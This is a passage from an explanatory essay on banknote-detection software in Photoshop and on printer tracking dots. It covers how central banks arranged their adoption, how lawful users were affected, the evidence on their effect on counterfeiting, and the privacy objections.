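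When few pictures show banknotes, even a detector with a low error rate can block more ordinary pictures than banknotes. Suppose that customers open a million pictures, of which 100 show protected banknotes. A detector that wrongly refuses one ordinary picture in a thousand would block about 1,000 of them, ten times the number of banknotes it could catch. Reducing the wrongful refusals to ten would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Designers can reach that rate by requiring stronger evidence before the software refuses a picture, but the software will then miss more banknotes.

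Adobe had little to lose from a missed banknote, since a forger could use another program, but a customer who could not open a family photograph would blame Adobe. The central banks could also accept some misses if they mainly wanted to discourage casual copying. A watermark in the note's artwork made the trade-off between missed banknotes and false alarms much easier, because the watermark rarely appears by chance in other pictures.

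At least one apparent false positive has turned up since. joeh87907460 (2020), in *Photoshop won't let me open a scanned image of play money*, complained that the program had refused a novelty "Trump2020" bill that nobody could mistake for a real one. Whoever printed the bill may have copied background artwork from a real note, along with the signal that the software detects. If so, the detector worked as designed, but the result was still absurd. An Adobe employee replied that there was no way to bypass the system.

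### What lawful users lost

A detector that never mistakes another image for a banknote can still block lawful work, because many pictures of banknotes are legal. US law permits colour reproductions that are one-sided and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the note, provided that the maker destroys the files afterwards. Photoshop CS could not check any of these conditions, so it refused a scan for a giant poster of a $20 note just as it refused one for a forgery. The Network World writer pointed out that the Secret Service could not have used Photoshop CS to make its own web page about banknotes if the page had shown the new $20.

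Adobe advised customers to ask the central bank for approved images. Wired found that the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing offered a few low-resolution pictures online with "SPECIMEN" across them in red. Anyone who needed a better image had to write to the bureau's director and wait about two weeks.

Permission to reproduce banknotes did not help either, because the software had no way to take account of it. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* reported the case of Jason Sheldon, a British graphic designer who had written authorisation from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes. Adobe's support staff first told him that he should not be scanning banknotes at all, then suggested that he ask the Bank for special notes that Photoshop would accept. The Bank had never heard of them. To keep making artwork from his own scans of banknotes, or prop money for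 television advertisements, he would have had to go back to Photoshop 7 and give up the newer features.

The complaints have continued for more than twenty years. In *Photoshop CC won't edit pictures of money* (2015), jmowreader, a newspaper employee, wrote that they could not open Associated Press news photographs that happened to include cash. A designer wrote in *Photoshop now prevents you from opening ANY image that may contain currency* (2018) that Photoshop had refused a stock photograph they had bought of a hand holding a fan of money. In *Does Photoshop secretly scan your images?* (2018), another customer reported the same problem with a picture from Adobe's own stock library.

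The refusals could also seem arbitrary. In *Photoshop not opening image with a corner of bank note showing* (2019), a photographer described two similar shots for a client, each showing only the corner of a note. Photoshop opened one but refused the other a week later. Murdoch's crops suggest an explanation. A small part of a note can trigger the detector, and some parts carry a stronger signal than others, but the photographer had no way of knowing which parts to keep out of the frame.

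In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, another photographer, Ripps (2025), reported on 18 December 2025 that the latest version would not open a picture of a receipt with some cash. The warning was about printing banknotes, but Ripps had only tried to open a file. Adobe's community manager explained that the central banks had asked for the feature. Ripps quoted the US rules and asked again how opening the picture could be illegal. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* probably comes closest to an answer. It explains that the law varies widely and that some countries treat any reproduction of their currency as a crime. Adobe sells one program worldwide, and it refuses the picture even for customers whose own law would allow it.

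Forum posts cannot show how many people the CDS has stopped, because customers whose pictures open have no reason to complain. One person in the 2015 thread wrote that they had edited images of money in Photoshop for more than twenty years without difficulty.

### Programs without the check

Older versions of Photoshop did not contain the detector, and people could keep using them. In a post to a security mailing list, *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures*, mightye (2004) argued that this made the refusal pointless. A forger wants to reproduce an existing picture and so gains very little from a new version's editing features, but lawful designers often needed them.

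GIMP, a free open-source image editor, also opened banknote images that Photoshop refused. Banknote News' *Scan modern notes without CDS problems* said its staff therefore used GIMP for pictures of modern notes, although they disliked its interface. The article also recommended buying older scanners that predated the check.

GIMP's developers could not easily have added the CDS. They distribute the program under the General Public License, which requires them to make its source code available, and Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that the closed-source module is incompatible with this licence. Publishing the module's source would have solved the legal problem, but a forger could then have removed the module. McCullagh (2004), in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*, expected that users would be able to switch off any such check in GIMP when they built the program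 from its source.

### Borrowing the signal

Central banks print the same five circles on many different notes, so a copier can recognise a banknote by finding those circles, although it cannot check who printed them. Earlier machines used three scans and a stored description of one note, and they recognised notes poorly.

In June 2004 a contributor to a cryptography mailing list suggested that people wear T-shirts with a picture of a protected banknote, so that police could not photocopy photographs of them. Gilmore (2004), a co-founder of EFF, quoted the suggestion in a reply and proposed an add-on for GIMP that would detect the banknote pattern. The T-shirt might not work, because Nieves and colleagues found that the circles in the pattern must be exactly the right size, and a photograph of a person would shrink them. They made the more practical suggestion of printing the pattern on other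 documents that people might want to protect from copying.

Someone has since done this on a large scale. In December 2025, people affected by a data breach at Harvard Pilgrim, an American health insurer, received settlement cheques, and a photograph of one shows several EURion constellations. The breach exposed the records of almost three million people, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Harvard Pilgrim Health Care to Pay $16 Million*. A copier like the one Clayton described should refuse to copy the cheques, even though they are not banknotes.

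Putting the pattern on cheques is not quite a misuse, since Omron's first patent already covered securities as well as banknotes, and its second added top secret documents. Cheques are also worth protecting because a good colour copy could help a fraudster. But the copier will equally refuse to make a colour copy for a recipient who wants one for their own records before paying the cheque in. If they scan the cheque, Photoshop should open the file unless whoever printed the cheque also included the watermark that the CDS detects.

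## How manufacturers came to adopt both without a law

No known statute required copier makers to print tracking dots, or Adobe to put banknote detection in Photoshop. Central banks got both technologies into products through private arrangements with manufacturers, whose participation they usually described as voluntary. Many of the details come from documents that EFF obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* covers items from 1995 to 2008, including a two-page distribution list for the copier-tracing system.

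### What the copier makers accepted and refused

The central banks' study group, SSG-2, dealt with the copier industry through the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members made all the world's colour copiers. The Bank of Japan had suggested involving them. By July 1995, Armand could report on three technologies.

The dot-based tracing system, developed by the JBMA, was already working. The common mark, a pattern on banknotes that copiers could recognise, was about a year away. Omron had developed it for the JBMA. Armand described both efforts as voluntary. SSG-2 saw two drawbacks to the mark: central banks would have to redesign their notes, and counterfeiters might get round it if its purpose became public.

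The third technology was a second kind of banknote detector. Papermakers would mix special fibres into banknote paper, and the copier would detect them with microwaves. SSG-2 wanted every copier to have both detectors, because a counterfeiter would find it hard to defeat two such different systems by trial and error. It admitted that this would make copiers more expensive.

The JBMA resisted because its members had never used microwaves in copiers and feared that the parts would interfere with each other. SSG-2 thought copiers could have the detector by the following summer, but the JBMA warned that a full evaluation might take two or three years. The central banks decided to send a few senior delegates to Japan to settle the matter. They also asked experts to study the legal issues that a ban on importing unprotected copiers would raise.

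The pressure did not work. Stone reported in a fax from the US agency that prints dollar notes (*Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting*, 1998) that the JBMA had rejected the fibres as unsuitable. Bekaert and Arjo-Wiggins, the two companies behind the fibres, had switched to magnetic fibres and radio waves but still had to convince the JBMA that the new version would work.

The JBMA accepted the common mark and signed a memorandum of understanding to put detectors in all new lines of colour laser copiers that went into production after 1 January 1997. By mid-1998 every major copier maker was installing them. Countries outside SSG-2 could pay for a different version of the mark, and eight had done so.

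### Who asked for the dots

Accounts of the dots' origin differ. FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy* attributes them to a programme that the US Secret Service devised and the government asked manufacturers to join. EFF reported in 2005 that the Secret Service had admitted to a deal with selected printer makers. Armand's letter credits the JBMA.

SSG-2 dates from 1993, so it cannot have started the practice if Crean was right that Fuji-Xerox began in the mid-1980s. The Secret Service could have started it, and Schoen thought it might have negotiated privately with manufacturers as early as the 1980s. This is compatible with Armand's account, because a company can develop a system voluntarily after a government has asked for one.

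In 1993, the industry began to turn its codes into a service for police in many countries. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, the JBMA proposed a "voluntary arrangement" under which each manufacturer sent it a list of codes every year. The association compiled the lists for law-enforcement agencies. Police could then scan a suspect note on an ordinary computer and use the BITMAP program to identify the machine's manufacturer.

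By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving BITMAP from Japan, still on floppy disks. The disks came with a list naming one contact at each manufacturer, including Canon, Xerox and Konica. These contacts answered police requests to identify a particular machine.

The JBMA paid for all of this until 1998. That June, delegates from 21 countries met in Stockholm for Armand's last meeting as chairman and learned that the JBMA now wanted 500,000 yen (about $3,500 at the time) for an upgrade, with further upgrades to follow every two years. Stone reported that the fee covered only part of the development costs and that manufacturers would keep identifying machines for free.

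Some manufacturers were slow to answer. SSG-2 was collecting information about them by 1997, and the Stockholm delegates were asked to report any trouble quickly. The US Secret Service had instructions to take complaints about response times to the JBMA. A statute could have set a deadline and a penalty, but the police instead had to rely on a trade association to pressure its own members.

### Recruiting the software companies

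Personal computers were a harder problem, because no single association represented everyone who made scanners, printers and image software. SSG-2 also needed a new detector, and in 1998 it hired Digimarc to adapt the watermarks the company already used to protect copyright. Stone called the new signal a "document recognition mark", or DR marc.

The Stockholm delegates liked the idea but did not know whether the software would withstand hackers, how quickly companies would adopt it, or what the royalties would eventually cost. They also worried about depending on one supplier. SSG-2 owned the copier marks, so any company could build a detector for them, but Digimarc's system relied partly on the company's own intellectual property. The delegates still set aside $1.5 million as a tentative payment for 1999 and agreed to share the group's costs according to the size of each country's economy.

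Digimarc filed the resulting 1999 contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It redacted so much of the public copy that even the definition of the CDS is mostly blank. The remaining text shows how the central banks could control distribution. Once their representative requested a licence for an organisation in writing, Digimarc had ten business days to offer one, and it could not withdraw the offer. It had to supply one item, not identified in the public copy, for free, but could charge for training and integration help. An escrow agent, a neutral custodian, would hold the source code and instructions for building the software. This gave the central banks some protection if their only supplier failed.

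In January 2004 a spokeswoman for the US Federal Reserve would not tell Route Fifty how many manufacturers used the free code, because the central banks had confidentiality agreements with them. At least one large company, Hewlett-Packard, had joined well before Adobe. mightye found the address of the central banks' website inside the driver for one of its photo printers, and traced the company's use of the software back to the summer of 2002 or earlier.

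The central banks also helped decide what Adobe told its customers. When complaints about Photoshop CS began, Connor drafted a reply for Adobe's forum and sent it to Richard Wall at the Bank of Canada, asking whether it was acceptable. The exchange appears in *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004), an email in which a Federal Reserve official told colleagues that the draft needed only minor edits and was "consistent with the CBCDG's communications policy". The central banks had already given Adobe a kit for dealing with journalists and telephone calls, but it contained nothing suitable for an online forum.

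According to Connor's draft, Adobe had included the CDS at the central banks' request. The draft did not mention a legal duty or a threat. The arrangement has lasted. Digimarc (2022) announced that the central banks had renewed its contract two years early, through the end of 2029.

### The proposed European law

*Euro banknotes* (2004), an article in the August bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB), called for EU-wide legislation requiring manufacturers and importers of personal-computer hardware and software to include the CDS. The mandate would have applied even to companies that had never agreed to take part.

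News reports made the plan sound more advanced than it was. In January, Newsday's *Adobe Helped Gov't Fight Counterfeiting* (2004), an Associated Press story, described a "formal proposal" to require such technology from all software companies. In August, EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004) relayed a newspaper report that the EU would draft the law by the end of the year. But the ECB's own article that month mentioned only a public consultation and the bank's "desire" to see a law.

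Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected to the draft's wording. Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency* quotes the draft as applying to any equipment, software or other product "capable of capturing images or transferring images into, or out of, computer systems". Felten pointed out that this describes the internet and almost every other general-purpose communication technology.

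The draft also contained the phrase "for the purposes of counterfeiting", which might have narrowed it, but it is unclear whether the phrase applied to the whole list or only to the last item, the manipulation and production of images. Even if it applied to the whole list, the draft covered products based on what they could do, and a forger can use almost any computer. A law limited to products designed mainly to scan, edit or print images would have met much of Felten's objection, but it would still have covered GIMP, whose open-source code users could change.

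McCullagh also pointed out that the plan assumed European law would reach whoever supplied the software. But students at Berkeley, in California, seemed to coordinate GIMP's development, and they might not care what a European government demanded.

The proposal almost certainly never became law. More than twenty years later, in an opinion on an EU programme to protect the euro from counterfeiters, the European Central Bank (2025) described the CDS as a technology that the CBCDG "supports and uses". It mentioned no duty on manufacturers, although the opinion would have been a natural place to mention one.

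It is less clear why the plan failed. Its broad wording may have contributed, and the case for urgency was weakening. The ECB counted about 307,000 counterfeit notes recovered in the first half of 2004, compared with 311,000 in the previous six months, and thought the rate might have stabilised. The bank could also improve the notes without anyone else's consent. A Reuters report on the plan, carried in Business Recorder, quoted the ECB's view that Europe had "traditionally focused on the banknotes" and put technical obstacles in counterfeiters' way.

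### How voluntary the arrangements were

The CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that leading manufacturers adopted the CDS voluntarily because they recognised the harm that counterfeit money does. But it also states that some countries are considering legislation, import restrictions and a preference for products with the CDS when governments buy equipment. A manufacturer that read this would know that it might eventually lose sales if it refused to adopt the CDS.

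Xerox explained more bluntly, in German documentation quoted by Schoen, that the DocuColor 5252 had a marking system and banknote recognition in line with the demand of numerous governments. *Tracking dots in printers* is sceptical too, describing the copier makers' arrangement as the kind of volunteering that companies do "to avoid ever finding out what compulsory looks like".

That description is fair to the copier makers' motives but exaggerates the central banks' power. The JBMA was already resisting the fibre detector in July 1995, when the central banks were privately studying an import ban. Almost three years later, it had not accepted a detector, and Bekaert and Arjo-Wiggins were still trying to persuade it. For copiers, "negotiated under the threat of a law" is therefore more accurate than "voluntary" or "compulsory".

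The software companies seem to have had more freedom. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it had not built the technology into Windows, and there is no sign that governments punished it. eWeek suggested that Adobe had felt milder pressure, since it would not have wanted to be known as the company that let criminals use its product to forge money. The magazine considered voluntary measures generally much better than federal legislation.

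Customers had no say in either arrangement. When the Dutch parliament questioned the economics minister about the dots, he agreed that manufacturers should inform their customers but did not require it, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints*.

### Why the arrangements lasted

A company has little reason to leave an arrangement like this if the device costs it less than the law that might follow a refusal. The explanation for the lack of defections can be set out as five premises:

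1. A few companies made most of the products, so the central banks could reach them.
2. These companies feared regulation if they refused.
3. The devices cost manufacturers and ordinary users little.
4. Governments and companies agreed on one target, counterfeit money.
5. Hardly any customers would choose a product because it lacked the device.

If all five are true, a company that refuses gains few customers, saves little money and makes a law more likely. The evidence for them varies, and some fit copiers better than software.

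It is well documented that few companies made copiers. One association represented the whole industry, so a single memorandum could cover all new production lines, and no copier maker had to fear that a rival would undercut it by omitting the detector. In software, the central banks persuaded several leading companies but never the whole market. Windows did not include the CDS, and GIMP could not easily include it.

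There is good evidence that the central banks considered regulation and that copier makers expected it. It is harder to show that fear of regulation was the deciding reason manufacturers adopted the technology, since Weinstein's account of the industry's motives relied on a conversation with one Xerox expert. Fear of the ECB's plan in particular does not easily explain why Hewlett-Packard was already using the software in 2002. The company may still have worried about a law, because SSG-2 had been discussing import controls on scanners since 1995.

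The fibre detector provides the best evidence that cost mattered. The JBMA accepted the common mark but refused the detector, which needed unfamiliar hardware, even though it faced the same central banks and the same threat of a law in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because the JBMA's stated objections were technical, while SSG-2 raised the effect on prices. Still, it suggests that the threat of a law was enough to get manufacturers to accept a cheap device but not an awkward one.

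Adobe similarly accepted the CDS only after rejecting versions that were slow and blocked too many innocent pictures. It told the Associated Press that the final version delayed Photoshop by "just a fraction of a second". Most users never opened a picture of a banknote, so the CDS inconvenienced the designers, photographers and newspapers that had lawful reasons to open one.

Agreement on the target is the best supported of the five. Governments everywhere treat counterfeiting as a crime, and the central banks were willing to pay for the work together. Every member had to contribute to a project, even members that would not benefit directly, a point emphasised in the Stockholm minutes. The central banks had put a signal in the notes, so the software companies did not have to decide which pictures to block. With the dots, the parties needed to agree only on what the marks were for.

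This agreement might not extend to other subjects. Some Adobe customers who complained in 2004 feared that the company would next restrict copyrighted or adult images, according to Newsday. No single body issues such images or could add the same signal to all of them, and countries disagree about which adult images to forbid.

The evidence about customers is the weakest. For years most buyers did not know that the dots or the CDS existed, so their purchases don't show whether they would have paid to avoid them. Connor told the Associated Press that Adobe had not announced the detector partly because the average consumer would never encounter it. Adobe has kept the CDS in Photoshop despite two decades of complaints, so it probably has not lost many sales because of it.

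Buyers of colour laser printers had less choice, because the major manufacturers' models all seemed to print some form of code. Someone who objected to the yellow dots could have bought an inkjet printer, on which Schoen found no such code, but only if they knew about the dots.

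## Whether they reduced counterfeiting

An anti-counterfeiting device can stop casual copiers, such as an office worker who photocopies a banknote after hours. It can also make counterfeiting harder for determined counterfeiters, who will look for a way round it, or help the police catch someone afterwards. A device may do one of these well and the others poorly.

Counterfeiting is much rarer, relative to the amount of cash in circulation, than it was when Adobe adopted the CDS. It is far less clear that tracking dots or banknote detection contributed much to the decline.

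### Counterfeiting rates since 2005

| Currency | Fakes per million genuine notes, around 2005 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 65 | 14 (2025) |
| US dollar | 100 | About 12, at most 25 (2023) |
| Pound sterling | 160 | Under 41 (2025) |
| Canadian dollar | 326 | 9 (2024) |

The latest euro rate comes from the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026), and the sterling rate from the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economist Judson, gives both dollar figures. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* gives the older Canadian rate, and the bank reported the rate of 9 for 2024.

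The older euro and sterling figures are less reliable. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) took them from a 2005 talk by a speaker from De La Rue, a British banknote printer. The same speaker put the Canadian rate at 1,000 per million, about three times the Bank of Canada's own figure. The US row also differs from the others because Judson estimated how many fakes are circulating at any one moment, whereas the other central banks count the fakes they find in a year.

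The counterfeiting rate can fall even while people receive more fake money. In the United States, the value of fakes passed to the public rose from $39.7 million in fiscal 2000 to $102 million in fiscal 2023, but Judson found that the amount of genuine currency more than quadrupled over roughly the same period. Currency News criticises the usual measure for counting all genuine notes in circulation, and proposes one based on the notes people use for cash transactions. Genuine notes kept in a safe lower the official rate but don't make anyone less likely to receive a fake.

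Recent counterfeiting figures have also moved in different directions. The number of fake euros rose in 2024, when the rate was 18 per million (Eunews, *False euros on the rise*, 2025), then fell by 20% in 2025. In Britain the number of fakes doubled from 99,000 in 2024, the lowest in more than thirty years, to 200,000 in 2025, according to the trade association Retra (2026). In Canada the number passed rose from 22,478 to 42,204 in the same year (RCMP, *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*). Photoshop included banknote detection in all these places throughout, so something else must explain the differences.

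### From copiers to ink-jet printers

Counterfeiters passed about $40 million in fake notes in the United States in fiscal year 2000, by all methods combined. The National Research Council had projected $1.6–2 billion for that year from copiers alone.

The council was right, however, to worry more about personal computers. Less than 1% of the fakes detected in the United States in 1995 were digital, compared with 54% in 2005. Small operations changed even faster. The share of the counterfeiting operations shut down in the United States that used digital equipment rose from under 20% in 1995 to 93% in fiscal 2001, according to the National Research Council. Its 2007 study also broke down the fakes passed in the United States in fiscal 2005:

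| Method | Value passed |
|---|---|
| Ink-jet printers | $29.2 million |
| Colour copiers and laser printers | $2.2 million |
| Offset presses | $23.5 million |
| Intaglio presses, which print from engraved plates | $1.4 million |

The low value of fakes made on copiers and laser printers may be the best statistical sign that the detectors in copiers had some effect. In 1992, before the industry agreed to install them, counterfeiters made $6–8 million in fakes on office copiers. In 2005, copiers and laser printers together accounted for about $2.9 million, including fakes that police seized before they were spent, even though colour laser printing had become far more common.

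But there are other explanations. Ink-jet printers were cheap and good enough that a counterfeiter might have chosen one even if copiers had still accepted banknotes. The United States also introduced redesigned notes from 1996. Even if the detectors did drive counterfeiters away from copiers, many seem to have switched to ink-jet printers. Ink-jet fakes increased by much more than copier fakes decreased, and they were harder to trace because ink-jet printers did not add the yellow dots.

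The CDS was meant to close this gap, but ink-jet counterfeiting kept growing in the first few years after Hewlett-Packard and Adobe adopted it. Ink-jet printers produced about half of the fakes passed in the United States in 2005. They produced 60% of the $103 million in fakes removed from circulation over eleven months in 2007–08, according to Secret Service figures in a newspaper article quoted in *Trends in Counterfeit Currency* (Schneier 2009). The two totals may not cover exactly the same notes. Early versions of the CDS recognised only some banknotes, and many people still had older software, but ink-jet counterfeiting might have grown faster without it.

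### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Central banks have other explanations for the decline. Judson credits more secure notes and public education for at least part of the US fall, but says it is impossible to know for certain how much each factor contributed. The Bank of England attributes the fall since 2019 to polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, successful police action and the move to electronic payments. The Bank of Canada attributed the decline in 2006 mainly to a new series of notes and police success in breaking up counterfeiting operations, helped by stricter courts and better checks by retailers. None of these sources lists tracking dots or banknote detection as a cause.

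The devices may still have had some effect. The National Research Council wrote in 2007 that blocks in printers, scanners and software "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but are "not a panacea". It offered no measurement to support "undoubtedly". The Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) had acknowledged that there was no definitive way to determine how well any one feature worked without data on how many fakes people make, stockpile and spend.

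Counterfeiting that the software prevents is particularly hard to measure because it leaves no fake notes to count. Police can count the fakes that reach a bank, but not the ones someone would have printed if Photoshop had opened the scan. Surveys would not help much either, since few people will admit to having tried to counterfeit money.

The 2007 committee suggested a mathematical model as a way forward. In the model, fakes go from production to a stockpile and then into circulation, until someone detects and removes them. Detectors in copiers and software reduce production, while features that cashiers can check make fakes harder to spend. The National Research Council illustrated the difference with two imaginary features:

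| Feature | Attempts to make a fake that it prevents | Attempts to spend a fake that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 10% | 90% |
| Hard to copy | 90% | 10% |

In either case, about 9 of every 100 planned fakes would be made and accepted once. But a fake has to fool someone each time it changes hands, and cashiers would keep rejecting most fakes of the note that was easy to check. Under the committee's assumptions, a third as many fakes of that note would be in circulation as of the note that was hard to copy. A copier detector resembles the hard-to-copy feature because it only affects production. The committee invented the percentages, so they don't measure how well real detectors work, but they help explain why central banks put so much effort into features that people can see and feel.

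Central banks still consider detection worthwhile. In its November 2025 opinion, the European Central Bank presented the CDS as part of the response to counterfeiters who use digital imaging equipment, alongside new banknote designs, training for cash handlers and technical analysis of fakes. The CBCDG also calls it one of several layers of protection. Neither gives a figure for its effect. Their continued support is only weak evidence that the CDS works well, because if it cost little, it would be worth keeping even if it prevented only a few fakes.

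### Comparisons that would help

There was no obvious control group for testing whether the devices reduced counterfeiting. The simplest test would compare countries that had them with countries that did not, but Japanese companies sold the same copiers around the world, and Adobe put the same detector in every copy of Photoshop CS.

Comparing notes with and without the detection signal in the same period would be more practical. Photoshop CS, for example, refused the new $20 note but opened the other dollar notes. If the refusal worked, ink-jet fakes of the new $20 should have become rarer relative to those of the other notes. Offset fakes should have changed much less, because professional printers could more easily avoid Photoshop. The Secret Service records both the denomination and the production method of the fakes it receives, so it may already have the data.

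Even this test would be imperfect, since the new $20 differed from the old one in more than its detection signal. The same problem arises in Canada, where the RCMP reported in the 2000s that counterfeiters tended to copy older series of notes, which had fewer security features. If those notes also lacked the signal, nobody can tell whether counterfeiters were avoiding the signal or the other features. A note that gained the signal but did not change in any other way would make a better test.

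Tracking dots could help measure the effect of copier detectors. When police find a fake made with toner, they can ask the manufacturer which machine printed it. If most such fakes came from models designed before 1997, when the industry began putting detectors in all new lines, that would suggest the detectors were stopping people with newer machines. If many came from newer models, counterfeiters were evidently bypassing the detectors.

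### Casual copiers

Sceptics argue that banknote detection inconveniences honest customers while real counterfeiters use presses, older equipment or software without the check. They can also point out that a fake doesn't have to be good, so counterfeiters don't need a perfect scan of a real note. The ECB reports that most euro fakes have no security features or only very poor imitations. According to the Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*, some of the fakes found in Germany in 2025 had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them.

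The usual reply is that many would-be counterfeiters give up easily. JB Zimmerman, a reader of Schneier's post, agreed that clever technology was of little use if shops accepted bad fakes. But he thought simple countermeasures on cheap printers were probably still worthwhile, because the typical forger did not want to put in much time, effort or money. This is plausible for someone who copies a note on impulse. If an office copier produces a black page, most people will probably not look into how it recognised the note, particularly if a colleague might walk in.

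The argument is weaker for people who plan ahead. The National Research Council described the typical opportunist as a young adult, perhaps 18, who prints a few notes at a time and uses the internet to learn how. Someone who searches for ways to imitate a security strip can also find out which programs open banknote scans. Some opportunists spent hours touching up colours and aligning the two sides of a note, and being blocked by one program would hardly have discouraged them.

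Detection could stop most people who try to copy a note and still barely reduce the number of fakes. Suppose 1,000 people each try to print two notes on impulse, and ten determined counterfeiters each try to print 5,000. A detector that stopped 90% of the impulsive group and none of the determined counterfeiters would prevent 1,800 fakes out of 52,000, or about 3%. It would also keep 900 people from committing a serious crime, which may be reason enough to have it.

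Tracking dots deter impulsive copying less than banknote-detection software does, because they don't block the copy and have no effect on people who don't know about them. Even after the 2004 news reports about the dots, a counterfeiter who knew about them could avoid them by buying an ink-jet printer.

### Determined counterfeiters

Neither measure makes counterfeiting much harder for a determined counterfeiter. Someone who wants to edit a scan can use GIMP or an old version of Photoshop, and someone who wants to avoid the yellow dots can use a press or an ink-jet printer. The copier detectors probably hindered counterfeiters the most, because a job that had taken one button now required a scanner, a computer and a printer. That was an obstacle in 1997, but any home office soon had all three.

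Counterfeiters with an offset press do not need a colour copier, and presses are still an important source of fakes. In Canada, they produced 121,438 of the 196,826 fakes that the RCMP recorded in 2025, or 62%, compared with less than 1% in 2014. These totals include notes that police seized before anyone spent them, so a few large raids can change the percentages considerably.

Special materials and printing methods are a greater obstacle to counterfeiters. In 1993, the National Research Council reported that Interpol rarely encountered fakes of currencies with sophisticated security features. The council's 2007 committee predicted in its summary that central banks would be unable to stop casual counterfeiters from copying the flat printed image. It recommended features that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce, such as windows in the note and surfaces with a distinctive feel. However, counterfeiters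 can now buy imitations of some security features, and the European Central Bank noted in its 2025 opinion that these are increasingly available online.

### Catching counterfeiters afterwards

Tracking dots are designed to help the police find counterfeiters, but they can help only if the counterfeiter used a machine that prints them. The CDS is not designed to help find anyone, and the CBCDG states that the system does not track how people use their computers or imaging tools.

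Colour copiers and laser printers made only about 4% of the fakes passed in the United States in fiscal 2005, by value. Even if every one of those fakes had carried a readable code that led to an arrest, the dots would not have helped with the other 96%. The council's 2007 study noted that ink-jet fakes might be "almost impossible to track" because people could print them anywhere and at irregular times.

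The dots may have been more useful in Canada, where toner machines made 32,008 fakes in 2014, or 42% of the total. The number fell to 3,245 the following year. Copier detectors had been on the market since the 1990s, so they cannot easily explain such a sudden drop. Police may have closed down one or more large operations, since $20 notes accounted for most of the fall in fakes passed that year. It is unclear from the RCMP figures whether tracking dots helped. By 2025, toner machines made fewer than 2% of Canadian fakes.

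Public statements about arrests are vague. Accounts from the Dutch police and Pagano of the Secret Service show that police used the codes in the dots, but neither account names anyone caught through them or documents an arrest that depended on them.

The strongest evidence that the dots were useful is that SSG-2 was concerned about manufacturers being slow to identify machines for the police. Delays would hardly have mattered if the identifications had been worthless. However, identifying a machine did not always lead police to its buyer, let alone to an arrest.

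Convictions are not a good measure of the dots' value either. The Secret Service told the National Research Council in 2005 that more than 90% of the counterfeiters it dealt with were convicted, but this rate covers all methods of counterfeiting and all kinds of evidence. The agency also examines every fake it receives for telltale features and records them in a database, so it can link notes from the same source without the dots.

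Some identified counterfeiters never reach a federal court. An investigator named Green, quoted in the article that Schneier reproduced, described offenders who printed a few bills on paper from an office supply shop and spent one or two in a store or bar. When police caught them, the sums were often so small that federal prosecutors would not take the case.

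## Secrecy, privacy and use beyond counterfeiting

Very few pages with tracking dots have anything to do with counterfeiting. A colour laser printer adds the same code to a school newsletter or a protest leaflet as to a fake banknote, and the code lasts as long as the paper. Critics have therefore worried more about other people who print in colour than about forgers.

### The privacy argument

EFF made the objection as soon as PC World's article appeared in 2004. In a post quoted by Quartz, it warned that governments could identify people who print political pamphlets or write about private medical conditions "with no legal process, no judicial oversight, and no notice". The argument has four premises:

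1. Printers mark every page, including pages that nobody has any reason to suspect.
2. Someone who reads the code can trace it to a person.
3. Manufacturers did not tell users about it.
4. No law limits who may read the code or for what purpose.

If all four are true, people who have done nothing wrong can no longer count on publishing anonymously on paper. They never agreed to this, and nothing protects them if someone misuses the code.

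Most colour laser printers mark every colour page. Defenders of this marking can point to a Secret Service specialist who told PC World that the agency gains information from the dots only when there has been a crime. But a page can still carry its code after the government changes that policy. Lee Tien, a lawyer at EFF, cited samizdat, the underground literature of the Soviet Union, and argued that such movements will always need the anonymity of simple paper documents.

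To trace the code to a person, an investigator needs the page and usually the manufacturer's sales records, which may be incomplete. Nobody can use the dots to watch what a whole city prints, whereas an internet provider can log the websites that all its customers visit. *Tracking dots in printers* calls the dots "a subtle system of mass surveillance". That is accurate about the marking, but investigators still have to start from a particular page.

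This protection has gaps. A good scan can replace the paper, as it did when the Pokémon collectors read dots in pictures of cards. An employer that owns the printer doesn't need the manufacturer's help, because it already knows the serial number and may also have a log of who printed what. Even an incomplete trace can be dangerous. In The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws*, Danny O'Brien of EFF gave the example of leaflets that the Chinese government disliked, where tracing them to one suburb or print shop could be enough to endanger the people behind them.

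Xerox had a partial defence for not giving notice of the dots. Peter Crean told Quartz that the company instructed its salespeople not to bring them up but to confirm them if a customer asked. However, customers can hardly ask about a feature they have never heard of. A notice on the machine would have reached the many users who never meet a salesperson because they print at work or in a copy shop.

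Neither the United States nor the European Union had a known law specifically about tracking dots, but Europe's general data-protection law covered personal data of every kind. Americans had less protection. The Secret Service specialist had described the agency's practice, but privacy advocates pointed out that no law required the government to keep to it.

The argument therefore shows that the dots create a risk, but not how often they have done harm. EFF's warnings describe what governments could do, but don't name anyone whom a government traced for publishing something lawful. This is only mildly reassuring, since a person identified through a secret code might never find out how it happened.

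### Banknote detection and privacy

The CDS also examines pictures that have nothing to do with money. But it only has to determine whether the program should continue, while a printer leaves a lasting record on the page.

The CBCDG says that the CDS does not track users, and that independent tests confirmed the system "does not affect individual privacy in any way". It does not name the testers or publish their results with this statement, which weakens the assurance.

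There are still good reasons to believe that the detector doesn't send out information about users. It can run entirely on the user's computer and doesn't need to know who the user is. Anyone who suspected otherwise could open a picture of a banknote in Photoshop and monitor whether the program sent anything over the network. Owners of colour printers have no comparable way to check who reads the tracking dots on pages they have handed out.

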